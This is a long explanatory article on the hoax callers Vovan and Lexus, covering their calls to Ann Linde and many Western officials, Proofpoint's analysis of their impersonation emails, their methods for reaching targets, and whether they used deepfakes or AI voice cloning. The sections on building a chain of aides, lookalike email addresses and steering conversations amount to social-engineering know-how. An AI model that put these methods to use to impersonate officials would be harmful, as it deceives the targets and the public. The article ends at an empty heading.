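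The embassy's wording also depended on the delay in publishing. Prosecutors moved against Navalny's organisations only in April, two months after the call. They accused the organisations of destabilising the social and political situation, according to a question to Linde from Söder (2021) on 27 April. By August Russia had declared his network extremist, but it had not yet done so in February, whatever Linde said then about supporting the opposition. A reader who believed TASS's date of 29 July could not have known this.

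Linde's sympathies were public anyway. She wrote in an answer that the Riksdag published after the prosecutors' move that she was following the decline of democracy and human rights in Russia with great concern. She called the authorities' treatment of Navalny and his organisation symptomatic of what the opposition and civil society faced.

Wiechel also wrote that Linde had touched on a subject where her words "could be interpreted" as proposing extrajudicial action. He didn't say what the subject was, and the accusation carries little weight because he didn't quote her. Linde did not respond to it.

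### The argument over the damage

The ministry told Expressen that the call had not affected relations with Russia. The embassy disagreed, calling such support for a "so-called opposition" clear interference in Russia's internal affairs and "directly harmful to our bilateral relations". It acknowledged that the call was a scam, but it blamed only Linde for what followed and did not criticize the two Russians who had deceived her.

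Two weeks later, on 16 August, Wiechel raised this complaint in the Riksdag. He quoted the embassy's statement that the call had damaged relations, contrasted it with the ministry's assurance, and asked what Linde based that assurance on. In his view, the call had harmed confidence in Sweden and limited its room for diplomacy.

It was reasonable to ask the ministry for its evidence, but the embassy's word was poor evidence for the opposite view. The embassy had an obvious interest in making support for Navalny look politically risky, and relations were already bad before the video appeared, as the February expulsions showed. Wiechel was hardly speaking for Moscow, since he described the callers as comedians suspected of links to the Russian regime. His party colleague Söder had spent the spring pressing Linde to be tougher on Russia. But an opposition politician looking for proof of a minister's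 failure could use the embassy's post, and this was one way the hoax affected Swedish politics.

Linde did not directly answer the question about relations. In *Svar på fråga 2020/21:3447 av Markus Wiechel (SD)*, dated 30 August 2021, she wrote that Sweden's and the EU's relations with Russia would remain "complicated" for as long as Russia challenged their interests and values. She neither repeated nor withdrew the ministry's claim that the call had done no harm.

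### Routines that were followed and failed

Söder had asked what Linde would do to avoid conversations held under false pretences, and whether the ministry's routines were good enough. Linde replied on 18 August that staff had followed the ministry's routines for preparing her conversations before this one, but that the routines unfortunately "were not sufficient in this case".

Linde's answer was more candid than those others had given. Boris Johnson's ministry and Justin Trudeau's office had both stressed how quickly they saw through the caller. Linde did not claim to have noticed anything during the conversation, which lasted more than ten minutes according to TASS and Wiechel. She also didn't blame her staff. If they had followed the routines and the impostors still got through, the routines needed changing.

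She named no new measure in her reply to Söder. Wiechel had also asked how she would improve the routines, and on 30 August she answered only that the ministry worked continuously to improve them, including those for preparing her conversations. She did not describe in either answer what staff had checked in February, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had tried to confirm the request with Volkov's real office.

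Linde defended the decision to take such calls. She told Söder that it was important to her to be open to contact and dialogue with civil society representatives from different countries, and that it was unfortunate that someone had exploited that openness. She had a point, because a minister can ask a foreign government to confirm a call through its embassy, but Navalny's staff could hardly ask the Russian embassy to vouch for them. Refusing every call that no embassy had confirmed would have kept out the real Volkov as well as Vovan and Lexus.

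## Whom have they deceived since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine?

Kuznetsov and Stolyarov reached two members of the British cabinet within a month of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Their earlier calls had moved between sanctions, pop singers and cartoon characters. Since the invasion they have mostly asked about the war, especially how long Ukraine's allies will keep paying for it.

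The personas changed less. Western officials now had a strong reason to take calls from Kyiv, so the pair kept playing Ukrainians. They were still posing as Petro Poroshenko in 2024, five years after he lost the presidency. They also kept posing as Western leaders, as they had when they called Juan Guaidó in 2019. The newer personas were African Union officials and, in calls to Ukrainian ministers in November 2026, rich foreign investors. The table lists the main calls with a reported persona and date.

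| Target | When | Persona | Publicised remark or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Wallace, UK defence secretary | March 2022 | Denys Shmyhal, Ukrainian prime minister | The caller's claim that Ukraine wanted a nuclear deterrent |
| Andrzej Duda, Polish president | November 2022 | Emmanuel Macron, French president | Fear of a direct confrontation with Russia |
| Angela Merkel, former German chancellor | Released February 2023 | Poroshenko | The Minsk agreements gave Ukraine time |
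| Christine Lagarde, head of the European Central Bank | Early 2023 | Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukrainian president | "Control" and the digital euro |
| Giorgia Meloni, Italian prime minister | Call September 2023, released November | African Union official | "A lot of fatigue" over the war |
| Thomas Bach, Olympic committee president | One recording released April 2024 | African Union Commission official | Exclusion of athletes who supported Russia's government |
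| David Cameron, UK foreign secretary | June 2024 | Poroshenko | No NATO invitation for Ukraine that July |
| Radosław Sikorski, Polish foreign minister | Released September 2024, months after the call | Poroshenko | NATO's "hypocritical" attitude; Nord Stream |
| Johann Wadephul, German member of parliament | February 2025 | Zelensky's staff | Military aid and Taurus missiles |
| Albin Kurti, Kosovo's prime minister | Call 11 February 2025, released 25 March | Latvia's president | Complaints about a US envoy |
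| Reza Pahlavi, Iranian exile | 4 March 2026 | Advisers to the German chancellor | Support for a wider attack on Iran |
| Deividas Matulionis, Lithuanian presidential adviser | Call May 2026, released by 1 July | Rustem Umerov, Ukrainian security official | Weak air defences |
| Madis Roll, Estonian presidential adviser | Released by 1 July 2026 | Umerov | An offer to help with "coordination" |
| Ukrainian ministers | November 2026 | German and Arab investors | The budget deficit and foreign money |

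### Two British ministers and the YouTube ban

In the call to Ben Wallace, the caller posing as Shmyhal said that Ukraine wanted its own nuclear deterrent to protect itself from Russia. The Russian government had already accused Ukraine of this, so the statement that helped Moscow most came from the caller, not the minister. Because viewers knew the caller was an impostor, the clip proved nothing about Kyiv's plans and could at most suggest that a British minister would listen calmly to them.

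Wallace disclosed the call before the pair had published any of it, saying he had grown suspicious and hung up. Priti Patel, the home secretary, then said the same thing had happened to her. The British government blamed the Russian state for the calls. On 22 March 2022 the Ministry of Defence asked YouTube to remove all the pair's videos, and YouTube banned them on 26 March.

The ban took away their easiest route to viewers outside Russia, but they kept making hoax calls, and their recordings still appeared in Western news. Luigi writes in *Kremlin Jesters*, a newsletter article on the pair's career, that they deceived the mayors of Warsaw, Berlin, Vienna and Budapest in a single operation in 2022. Each mayor believed the man on screen was Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv.

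### Private remarks about the war

On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in Poland, and for some hours nobody knew whether Russia had fired on a NATO country. The pair called President Duda that evening. In an RIA Novosti interview, *Вован и Лексус: мы показываем миру политиков без прикрас* (2026), they said they first called his office posing as Lithuania's prime minister, but Duda declined to talk. They tried again as Macron and got through.

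By their account, Duda was very frank and said he was afraid of a direct confrontation with Russia. Such a fear was understandable, because NATO governments were publicly saying they wanted to avoid a war with Russia, and the risk of one was unusually high that night. Duda's office later said that he had realised he was talking to an impostor and ended the call. It was the second time the pair had deceived him.

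Accounts of what Angela Merkel said in her call grew stronger after it was published. According to Luigi, she told the caller posing as Poroshenko that the Minsk agreements had given Ukraine time to strengthen its defences. She had said much the same in a newspaper interview in December 2022. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Вован и Лексус раскрыли подробности беседы с Меркель о минских соглашениях* (2026) reports the callers' claim in August 2026 that she had admitted the agreements served only to deceive Russia while the West pumped weapons into Ukraine. On 20 February 2023 the same newspaper had reported that Merkel confirmed the agreements were meant to buy Ukraine time. A government can sign a ceasefire to gain time without intending to break it, though the unpublished part of the call may contain more.

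The pair spoke to Giorgia Meloni in September 2023, during the week of the United Nations General Assembly, when she was meeting a series of African leaders. They released the audio about six weeks later. According to La Voce di New York, an Italian-language news site, the callers posted the 13-minute conversation on Rumble, RIA Novosti picked it up, and the Italian media then covered it.

La Voce di New York quotes Meloni as saying "everyone is already tired of Ukraine!". In Luigi's quotation, she instead sees "a lot of fatigue" on all sides and thinks the moment is near when "everybody understands that we need a way out". The shorter version reads as if it had been condensed and translated into Russian and back, and it describes people as tired of Ukraine rather than of the war. In the same answer, Meloni said the way out had to be acceptable to both sides without destroying international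 law, which would rule out a settlement that simply rewarded the invasion.

Still, the recording embarrassed her for a good reason. She had backed Ukraine in public without visible doubts, but told a stranger in private that the allies were running out of patience. La Voce di New York notes that her support for Ukraine did not waver in the call. A politician can support a policy and still worry about how long it will last.

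David Cameron revealed more. According to Luigi, he told a caller posing as Poroshenko in 2024 that Ukraine would not get an invitation at NATO's July summit and that Zelensky should not complain about it. That forecast proved correct. Cameron also described a private dinner at which he had persuaded Donald Trump to push Republicans to vote for military aid to Ukraine.

In February 2025, the month of a German general election, the pair posed as members of Zelensky's staff in a call with Johann Wadephul, a senior Christian Democrat. The 20-minute call covered military support and Taurus, the long-range cruise missile that Ukraine wanted and the outgoing German government had refused to send. Wadephul still became foreign minister that May.

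### Sikorski and the American visitor

When the pair deceived Duda in 2022, Radosław Sikorski, then in opposition, shared the recording and mocked him. On 12 September 2024 they released a conversation in which Sikorski, by then foreign minister, mistook one of them for Poroshenko. Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, describes a video of just over 24 minutes with obvious cuts. It isn't clear what Sikorski could see on his screen, although he ended by saying it was "good to see you".

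Two of his remarks made the news. One was that NATO had a "hypocritical" attitude to Ukrainian membership. He called it "somewhat hypocritical" because the alliance offered Ukraine membership only after Ukraine had won the war and no longer needed it. He was complaining that NATO was doing too little for Ukraine, although the word "hypocritical" on its own makes it sound as if a Polish minister was turning against the alliance. He added that some western European governments were using membership as a bargaining chip with Russia, "which is maybe not a bad thing".

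The other remark concerned the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022. Asked who was responsible, Sikorski said only "we have our suspicions", but added that the Americans "had advanced knowledge of it and didn't stop it". He did not accuse Washington of carrying out the attack. The Washington Post had already reported in 2023 that the United States learned three months beforehand of a Ukrainian plan to attack the pipeline.

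The foreign ministry's spokesman, Paweł Wroński, said that nothing in the conversation differed from what Sikorski said in public interviews. That is easy to believe for most of the conversation. Sikorski said Poland had "zero willingness" to send troops to Ukraine and backed a training scheme for Ukrainians in the EU that Poland had already announced. The defence is weaker on Nord Stream. When a foreign minister says "we now know", he lends his government's authority to a newspaper report, and "didn't stop it" comes close to a reproach.

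Some of his remarks would have caused trouble at home even if the callers had not been Russian pranksters. He called Duda's talk of hosting American nuclear weapons "unhelpful" and even "harmful", and said people should not collect benefits "for being draft dodgers".

The ministry called the recording "garbage Russian propaganda" from jokers sponsored by the security services. Wroński said the conversation had taken place months earlier and the callers had probably chosen that day because US Secretary of State Antony Blinken was arriving in Poland for talks.

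The ministry's statement about the delay is good evidence because it could tell roughly when its minister had spoken to "Poroshenko", though it gave no exact date. By July, Poland was signing up Ukrainians for the training scheme that Sikorski mentioned. That is consistent with a call in early summer, but he may have discussed the plan earlier.

The ministry guessed that the pair waited until Blinken, the American secretary of state, was in Warsaw. That is plausible, because the remarks were about American foreknowledge of sabotage, but only the callers can confirm it. The pair had held Ann Linde's recording for five months and Justin Trudeau's for ten, so a delay of some months is normal for them and needs no special explanation.

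### Money, sport and the Balkans

Some of the calls were less about the war than about other disputes between Russia and the West. In early 2023, Christine Lagarde spoke to a caller posing as Zelensky about the digital euro, an electronic form of cash that the European Central Bank was considering. According to EUvsDisinfo, the pair published selected excerpts as proof that the real motive was "control", which fit Russia's portrayal of the EU as authoritarian. Control of payments can mean checks on money laundering as well as power over what people buy, and the excerpts encouraged the second interpretation. According to some accounts, Lagarde also said that the currency might arrive that October. That month, the bank's governors decided only to begin preparing for a digital euro.

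The pair called Thomas Bach, president of the International Olympic Committee (IOC), posing as officials of the African Union Commission, a pretense that had also fooled Meloni. The IOC had to decide on what terms Russians could compete at the 2024 Games in Paris. In March 2024 it disclosed the hoax and said the calls appeared to come from the group that had already targeted several political leaders. In a recording the pair released in April, Bach says the Games would exclude Russian athletes who had made statements in support of their government.

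The IOC had already said publicly that it would bar athletes who actively supported the war. If Bach really spoke of support for the government, he went further than that rule, since an athlete can support the government without supporting the war. Or he may have stated the rule loosely to someone he thought already knew it.

Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, used the recording to accuse Bach of a political and "apparently, criminal conspiracy" with Ukraine to keep strong Russian competitors out of sport. Bach's remark about eligibility doesn't establish a conspiracy, but the ministry could cite a recording of the IOC president himself, which made the charge sound better founded than it was.

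On 11 February 2025, two days after Kosovo's parliamentary election, Albin Kurti took a call from a man who said he was the president of Latvia. Dimitrievska (2025), in *Russian pranksters trick Kosovo PM Kurti in fake call*, reports that Kurti said Serbia and Russia were waging a hybrid war against him. He also complained that Richard Grenell, a former American envoy to the region, had worked against him for four years, helped to topple his earlier government and accepted a decoration from Serbia while pretending to be neutral.

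It was an awkward time to revive Kurti's old quarrel with Grenell, because Grenell was working for Trump again and Kosovo depends heavily on American support. When the video appeared six weeks later, Kurti's office confirmed the hoax and said that "Russia is obsessed with Kosovo." It explained that many people had been calling to congratulate Kurti on the election and that there had not always been time to verify each caller fully.

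EUvsDisinfo is the main source for two further calls. In 2025 the pair spoke to Salome Zourabichvili, a supporter of Georgia's anti-government protests whose term as the country's president had ended the previous December. Social media accounts shared excerpts in which she discussed the protests and Western support for them, presenting her words as evidence that foreigners were organising a "colour revolution", the Kremlin's usual term for an uprising it attributes to the West. Foreign sympathy for a protest, or even foreign money, does not show that foreigners started it.

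In March 2026 the pair pressed Vivian Motzfeldt, Greenland's foreign minister, on whether Russia and China threatened the island. Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, then discussed the call. EUvsDisinfo sees this as the familiar claim that Russia is no danger to Europe and that European governments exaggerate the risk to justify military spending. Trump had cited Russia and China in arguing that the United States should own Greenland, so a Greenlandic minister could have her own reasons to play the danger down.

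### Pahlavi and "Adolf"

Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, has lived in exile since his youth and wants to lead a transitional government in Tehran. On 4 March 2026, while the United States and Israel were attacking Iran, he joined a Zoom call with two men posing as advisers to Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. One of them, Stolyarov, introduced himself as Adolf and had slicked-back hair, a small black moustache and a Russian accent.

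According to Luigi, the conversation began soberly, with questions about Iran and the role of the United States. Adolf then said that Germany was ready to join the attack, and Pahlavi welcomed the news, saying that "the more countries we have in coalition", the better. Towards the end, Adolf said that his grandfather had met Pahlavi's father in Tehran in the 1940s while serving in the German army. "That's very interesting, good to know," Pahlavi replied. Soon afterwards his adviser, Justin Forsyth, called him away to another meeting. It is unclear whether Forsyth had recognised the hoax.

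In their August interview with RIA Novosti, the callers said Pahlavi wanted the bombing to continue until Iran was completely destroyed. None of the remarks Luigi quotes goes that far. Pahlavi wanted more countries to attack the Iranian regime, and said the first task after its fall would be to neutralise the Revolutionary Guards, its most powerful armed force. Being heard to welcome more foreign bombers is still damaging for someone who hopes Iranians will accept him as their leader.

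### The false Umerov and the Baltic drones

In May 2026 Deividas Matulionis, the Lithuanian president's chief adviser, took a call from someone he believed to be Rustem Umerov, then secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. Ukraine had stepped up its drone attacks on targets inside Russia that spring, and some of the drones had strayed over the Baltic states. Lithuania declared its first red air alert on 20 May. By 1 July the pair had posted the audio on their Telegram channel, with Russian dubbed over Matulionis's English.

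Russian state media took up Matulionis's reported remarks on air defence. One of the callers told Vesti.ru that Matulionis had said Lithuania's system was so poor that "we don't even see these drones". The quotation is translated from the caller's Russian wording. The weakness was not much of a secret, since drones had just crossed Lithuania's border.

Matulionis confirmed the call at once but doubted that pranksters were behind it. In Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026), he says he would find it strange if pranksters took up so serious a topic, and he suspects Russian intelligence. His reasoning is weak, because Vovan and Lexus had been asking officials about weapons since 2014. He knows the real Umerov and was "almost convinced" by the voice, which he thinks the callers imitated with AI. His side initially believed the phone number was Umerov's and later found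 that only the last four digits were genuine.

A recording of Madis Roll, the Estonian president's national security adviser, came out at the same time, and Russian outlets gave it far more prominence. RT en Español's *Asesor presidencial estonio cae en una broma y ofrece ayuda a Kiev* (2026) said in its headline that he had offered to help Kyiv attack St Petersburg. The quotation below the headline reads, in translation from RT's Spanish, "If problems arise with the coordination [of the attacks], let me know." RT added the bracketed words, and the headline's claim depends on them.

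Without the bracketed words, Roll offered to help if coordination ran into difficulties. He may equally have meant help with the attacks or with keeping Ukrainian drones out of Estonian airspace, which the two governments badly needed to discuss. The caller's preceding question would probably show which he meant. Utro.ru (2026), a Russian news site, ignored the ambiguity and wrote that Roll had openly admitted Estonian help with the strikes. Yet the same article says the Kremlin had earlier allowed that Ukraine might be using Baltic airspace without those countries' knowledge.

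Zakharova responded much as she had to the Bach recording. According to Argumenty Nedeli (2026), a Russian weekly, she said countries willing to help Ukraine strike Russia were accomplices of Kyiv's "terrorists".

Matulionis said that people were using Umerov's identity more and more often to approach security officials in Europe, and that Umerov had spoken publicly about it. Four months later, Vovan and Lexus deceived OpenAI with the same persona.

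### Investors for Ukraine

Vesti.ru reports that the pair hoaxed Ukrainian ministers twice in November 2026. Posing as a rich German investor, they discussed the 2027 budget deficit with Serhii Marchenko, the finance minister, and his deputy. They then dressed up as Arab investors to hoax Oleksandr Kravchenko, the economy minister, and Taras Vysotskyi, the minister for agrarian policy.

Almost everything known about these calls comes from the callers, who told the story to amuse people. Stolyarov said the sheikhs ate pork during the call and nobody minded. Kuznetsov told Vesti.ru that he had worn a Tatar skullcap because he had no Arab headdress, and that the ministers had "dollars" in their eyes. He said Kravchenko was so pleased that he brought in Vysotskyi, who brought in the head of an agricultural company. The officials may have been as greedy as he suggests, but they may also have thought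 it unwise to question a potential donor about his clothing.

Vesti.ru published about half a dozen stories based on the two hoaxes in ten days. According to one headline, the finance ministry admitted that Kyiv had no money for the coming year. A finance minister who thinks he is talking to an investor has good reason to emphasize his budget gap, and Ukraine had been filling such gaps with foreign aid since 2022.

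Life.ru's *Ждали арабских богачей, а нарвались на лже-Зеленского* (2026) reports that on 2 December the pair released a call to Odesa city officials, whom they had offered $100 million on behalf of an imaginary Arab family. The Russian TV station Channel Five (2026) says the officials offered the callers beaches with palaces and tried to excuse corruption, before someone posing as Zelensky broke up the talks.

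### Who paid for the hoaxes

Among the foreign governments, Italy's suffered the clearest consequence. Francesco Talò, Meloni's diplomatic adviser, took responsibility for the call and resigned within days of the recording's release. Most of the politicians suffered little more than embarrassment, and Sikorski stayed in office. The calls were riskier for people who were within reach of Russian law or depended on Russian readers. Russian booksellers stopped selling books by the exiled writers Boris Akunin and Dmitry Bykov after Vovan and Lexus called them in December 2023.

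Claims about public opinion are much harder to support. EUvsDisinfo writes that the calls "reinforced" Russian narratives about a tired and divided West, and it can show that pro-Kremlin outlets repeated them. This is good evidence of circulation, but it cannot show whether anybody in Italy or Georgia changed their mind, because those outlets already promoted this view. The callers' belief that they open people's eyes is no better supported.

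The pair also get credit for stunts that never happened. In September 2026 a story spread on Facebook that Vovan had entered a NATO summit as an Estonian minister and spent 15 minutes talking to the participants. The Lithuanian news site 15min traced the story to a three-year-old joke (*Trejų metų senumo pokštas virto „naujiena“*, 2026).

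## How do they get officials to join a call and keep talking?

Most of the deception happens before the target joins the call. Vovan and Lexus first have to find an office that will take their request seriously and then get an appointment, which usually means convincing several aides. By the time a minister joins, other people have already treated the callers as genuine.

### From the persona to the appointment

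The pair choose to impersonate someone the target would like to hear from but does not know well. In The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*, they said they posed as Leonid Volkov in 2021 because his boss, Alexei Navalny, was in the news, Stolyarov looked a little like Volkov, and few Western politicians had met the real man.

Having something to offer helps the caller keep an official talking. *From an Art Form to a Weapon* (Bučiūnas, 2025) describes a call to Spain's defence minister in late 2017, soon after Catalonia had declared independence. The caller posed as her Latvian counterpart and told her that the Catalan leader, Carles Puigdemont, was a Russian spy nicknamed "Chipolino", a name Russians know from a children's story about an onion. A defence minister could hardly ignore such a tip from a NATO ally.

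Vovan and Lexus usually email or phone other people before they contact the target. "We go from the smallest person and higher and higher," Stolyarov told Meduza in 2016, in an interview that Bučiūnas quotes. Each person gives away a little information, and the pair draw a diagram of who is connected to whom. Stolyarov said it took a chain of ten people to reach Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The recording of that call is disputed, so the only evidence for the chain is the callers' own account.

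There is better evidence for the indirect approach to Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, in March 2022. According to IST, someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed another government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence. Because the request reached the ministry through colleagues, it probably looked safer than it was.

Sometimes the pair need only a letter. In March 2016 they sent one to a lawyer for Nadiya Savchenko, a Ukrainian officer who was on trial in Russia and on hunger strike. The letter, supposedly from Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, urged her to eat, and she ended the strike the next day. Bučiūnas takes this account from the Russian state broadcaster RT. If it is right, the pair changed what she did without speaking to her, because the message came through someone she trusted.

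Staff then arrange a time, often well in advance. Rihards Kols, who chaired the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee, received a letter from the false Volkov on 16 March 2021, and the meeting took place a week later, according to Russian Life (2021). Babel's *Berlin Mayor Franciska Giffai spent half an hour talking via video link* reports that Berlin's city government agreed in early June 2022 to a call with the false mayor of Kyiv on 24 June.

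A delay like this gives staff time to check, but it may instead reassure them, because an appointment that has been in the diary for three weeks looks as if somebody has already checked it. This is an inference, but it would help explain why the Swedish foreign ministry's routines failed in Ann Linde's case.

The pair have help. Bučiūnas reports that somebody looks up the schedules of the officials they plan to call, and that the pair have admitted using volunteers and several phones and SIM cards. For their December 2023 call to the exiled writer Boris Akunin, they hired voice actors to play Volodymyr Zelensky and his culture minister, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. It is unclear how many people help them regularly, or who pays for the help.

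### The emails that Proofpoint tracked

The main technical evidence about their approaches is *Don’t Answer That! Russia-Aligned TA499 Beleaguers Targets with Video Call Requests*, a study by Proofpoint, an American email security company that calls the pair TA499. It covers emails from early 2021 to the end of 2022. The entry *TA499* in Malpedia, an online catalogue of hacking groups, dates the study to 7 March 2023 and lists Zydeca Cass as its author.

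| When | Persona | Sender's address | Recipients or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, and again in late 2022 | Volkov; in 2021 also a "Julia" | A domain named after Navalny's team | People who had publicly supported Navalny |
| 2021, early 2022, and again from September 2022 | Oleksandr Merezhko, a Ukrainian member of parliament | A domain in Merezhko's name | In early 2022, people who had spoken about arming Ukraine or sanctions on Nord Stream 2 |
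| From March 2022 | Denys Shmyhal, Ukraine's prime minister, his assistant, or the Ukrainian embassy in Washington | Accounts at Ukr.net, a public email provider, mostly with "embassy" in the name | Officials, chief executives, celebrities and donors to Ukraine |
| Mid-2022 | The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A British domain containing the agency's initials | Aides to senior officials, with "URGENT" in the subject line |

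The callers began sending more emails in late January 2022, about a month before Russia invaded Ukraine. After the invasion they became more aggressive, and they stayed active for the rest of the year. Almost all their emails were now about the war, whereas many in 2021 had been about Navalny. In March 2022 they also began targeting celebrities and business people, including chief executives, more than four years before they reached OpenAI.

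They followed the news closely. In early 2021 they wrote to people involved in the 2 February statements condemning Navalny's arrest and in reintroducing an American bill against Russia the next day. The IAEA emails coincided with a public warning by the agency's real head about the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

Proofpoint found no malware in any of the emails. They contained only messages and invitations, so software that scans for dangerous attachments would have found nothing to block. The researchers connected new addresses to old ones because the callers kept putting the new ones in the "To" or "CC" line of emails sent from the old ones. The callers may have been careless, or they may have wanted to make it look as if several offices were involved.

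A plausible email address can mislead even people who study the pair. Bučiūnas gives a Ukr.net address as an example of the kind Ukraine's embassy in Washington uses, but Proofpoint lists the same address as one the pair used.

The study's findings are also consistent with the call to Linde in February 2021. The callers' Navalny domain had addresses for Volkov and a "Julia", which match the two personas in that call. The callers were also writing to Navalny's sympathisers that month. The request to Linde's ministry may well have come from that domain, but nobody has published the email.

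As a security vendor, Proofpoint has a commercial interest in making such threats look serious. This is more of a concern for its opinions about motive, such as its description of the pair as "patriotically motivated", than for the addresses and subject lines, which other recipients can compare with their own mail. The study gives no figures for how many emails the callers sent or how many recipients agreed to talk. Proofpoint could not establish how much support the pair get from the Russian government or confirm that they had used deepfakes.

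In another case, a prankster posed as a former American ambassador to Moscow in live video calls, according to a 2023 AFP report carried by the South China Morning Post.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of their emails since. Proofpoint expected them to set up new addresses, so the 2022 addresses are a poor guide to what an official might receive today. Judging by the best-documented calls of 2026, they now also seem to rely on personal introductions and, as with the Lithuanian adviser Deividas Matulionis, on phone numbers that resemble the real one.

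### How the conversation turns

According to Proofpoint, the callers let the target volunteer as much as possible during the serious opening part of a call. When the target starts asking questions, they keep the conversation going by echoing the target's own answers. This helps an impostor hide ignorance, since an official who hears their own views repeated may take it for agreement between allies.

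The fake Vitali Klitschko spent the first 15 minutes asking Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, how the city was coping with Ukrainian refugees. Her spokeswoman called this part "a completely normal conversation", according to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022). Flattery also helps. In December 2023, a fake African Union official began a call with Leo Varadkar, the Irish prime minister, by praising his speech at the United Nations.

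The callers then ask leading questions, often supplying the most quotable words themselves. One of the pair posed as the German politician David McAllister to talk to Epiphanius, the head of Ukraine's newly independent Orthodox church. The caller said he hoped Epiphanius would one day "bless the army to free Crimea and Donbass", and Epiphanius replied that God was on Ukraine's side. But when asked how Crimea could return, he said its people would want to come back if Ukraine became a strong state, according to Bučiūnas. Someone who heard only the first exchange would think the bishop was endorsing a military campaign, though he sounds much more peaceful in the second.

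Targets may also volunteer more than the caller asks for. Žygimantas Pavilionis, a Lithuanian member of parliament, told the fake Volkov that Lithuania's president was just a "symbolic figure" who could be ignored. The opposition then collected about 50 signatures to start a no-confidence procedure against the speaker of parliament. Pavilionis probably spoke freely because he thought he was talking to a political ally who had no reason to repeat his remarks in Lithuania.

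According to Proofpoint, the false Volkov asked for money and encouraged targets to say what they would do for Navalny's movement. Once a target had done so, the callers turned to antics. A private hearing with Australian senators in April 2021 followed this order. The senators first asked Navalny's supposed representatives about his health and sanctions. The callers then suggested that Australia send Navalny bitcoin and subscribe to their YouTube channel. Finally, they claimed that Russian oligarchs were stealing kangaroos, platypuses and echidnas and flying them to Russia for safaris.

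The absurd part makes the recording entertaining, but it often ends the conversation, which is a good reason to leave it until last.

Some targets grow suspicious before the caller says anything absurd. Giffey became suspicious when the false Klitschko asked her to send young Ukrainian men back to fight, according to Human Rights Watch (2022). It was a strange request for the real mayor to make, though not a silly one.

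Afterwards the callers edit the recording "for emphasis", as Proofpoint puts it, and publish it for Russian and English-speaking audiences.

### Did they use deepfakes?

Vovan and Lexus probably did not use deepfakes in 2021, and nobody has proved that they have used them since. The claim that they do has come up repeatedly, mostly from people they had just deceived.

On 22 April 2021 Kols wrote on Facebook that he had been fooled by a fake Volkov, and posted two pictures that supposedly showed the real Volkov and the fake one. The real Volkov shared them the same day. He called the resemblance "impressive" and wrote "Welcome to the deepfake era", according to The Moscow Times (2021). The next day, Kols and his Lithuanian and Estonian counterparts issued a statement blaming media manipulated or generated by AI.

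News outlets repeated the claim with varying caution. Current Time's *Deepfaking The Russian Opposition* reported that someone had "apparently" cloned Volkov's face and voice. Dutch MPs had also spoken to the impostor. DutchNews' *Navalny aide urges politicians to wise up to Kremlin’s use of deepfakes* (2021) attributed the likeness to "image manipulation".

The callers told The Verge that Stolyarov had played Volkov with makeup and carefully chosen camera angles. They supplied a photograph of Stolyarov in costume and some of their correspondence with the targets. They also said that the picture Volkov thought was fake came from a genuine video and was their account's profile image. That would explain why Volkov wrote that it looked like his real face and wondered how they had got it onto Zoom.

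The callers' account is much better supported. The photograph shows that Stolyarov could pass for Volkov, at least on a poor connection, while the politicians offered no technical evidence of a deepfake. Gerald Holubowicz complained about the lack of evidence at the time, in a post reproduced by journalism.design. Some doubt remains, because the evidence for the look-alike comes from two professional hoaxers who enjoy saying that they fooled parliaments with simple makeup. But the politicians also had a motive to blame a deepfake, since, as The Verge pointed out, being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by a man in makeup.

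Proofpoint mentioned both the reports of a deepfake and the callers' denial. But SecurityWeek's *Pre-Deepfake Campaign Targets Putin Critics* reports that the company did not believe the pair had used deepfakes and thought they had relied on an actor instead. The pair later called a video series "Deepfake Show", with Stolyarov as Volkov in the first episode. The title is more likely a joke about the politicians' deepfake excuse than an admission that the pair used one.

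The method behind the false Klitschko calls of June 2022 is less clear. Berlin's city government wrote that the caller was "apparently" a deepfake, and Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022) refers to manipulated footage. The investigative journalist Daniel Laufer compared five published images from the call with an interview Klitschko gave that April. Fortune (2022) reports that the backgrounds and facial expressions matched exactly. Laufer also saw none of the flaws that AI then usually left around a moving head.

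So the callers almost certainly used real footage of Klitschko, but it is unclear what they did to it. The South Tyrol news site stol.it reported that they had matched his lip movements to the caller's words in real time, which would make it a deepfake. Laufer thought they had simply reused the old video. His explanation is better, because altering the lips should have changed the expression in at least some of the stills, although five is a small sample. Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch centre for the study of Germany, noted that advanced technology may have been unnecessary because an interpreter translated the conversation. Giffey was listening to the interpreter, so she had less reason to notice whether Klitschko's mouth matched the words.

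In September 2024, Brussels Signal's *Russian pranksters release deepfake footage of conversation with Ukrainian ex-president* used the word "deepfake" for Radosław Sikorski's call with the fake Poroshenko but gave no evidence for it. The Polish foreign ministry's response, as the article reports it, doesn't mention AI either.

Matulionis's call in May 2026 is the most plausible case of AI voice cloning, because he knows the real Rustem Umerov. razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It* treats the cloning as established and says he remained convinced for nearly three months. That cannot be right, since the call took place in May and the recording came out by 1 July. In Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters*, Matulionis says only that the callers "likely" used AI.

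The technology was available by then. In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages sent over Signal, according to Biometric Update. A live conversation is harder to fake than a recorded message, but Umerov's many public speeches would have given the callers plenty of material. A skilled mimic on an ordinary phone line could also have fooled Matulionis. An analysis of the original audio might show whether the callers used AI, but nobody seems to have published one.

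### Why experienced people go along with it

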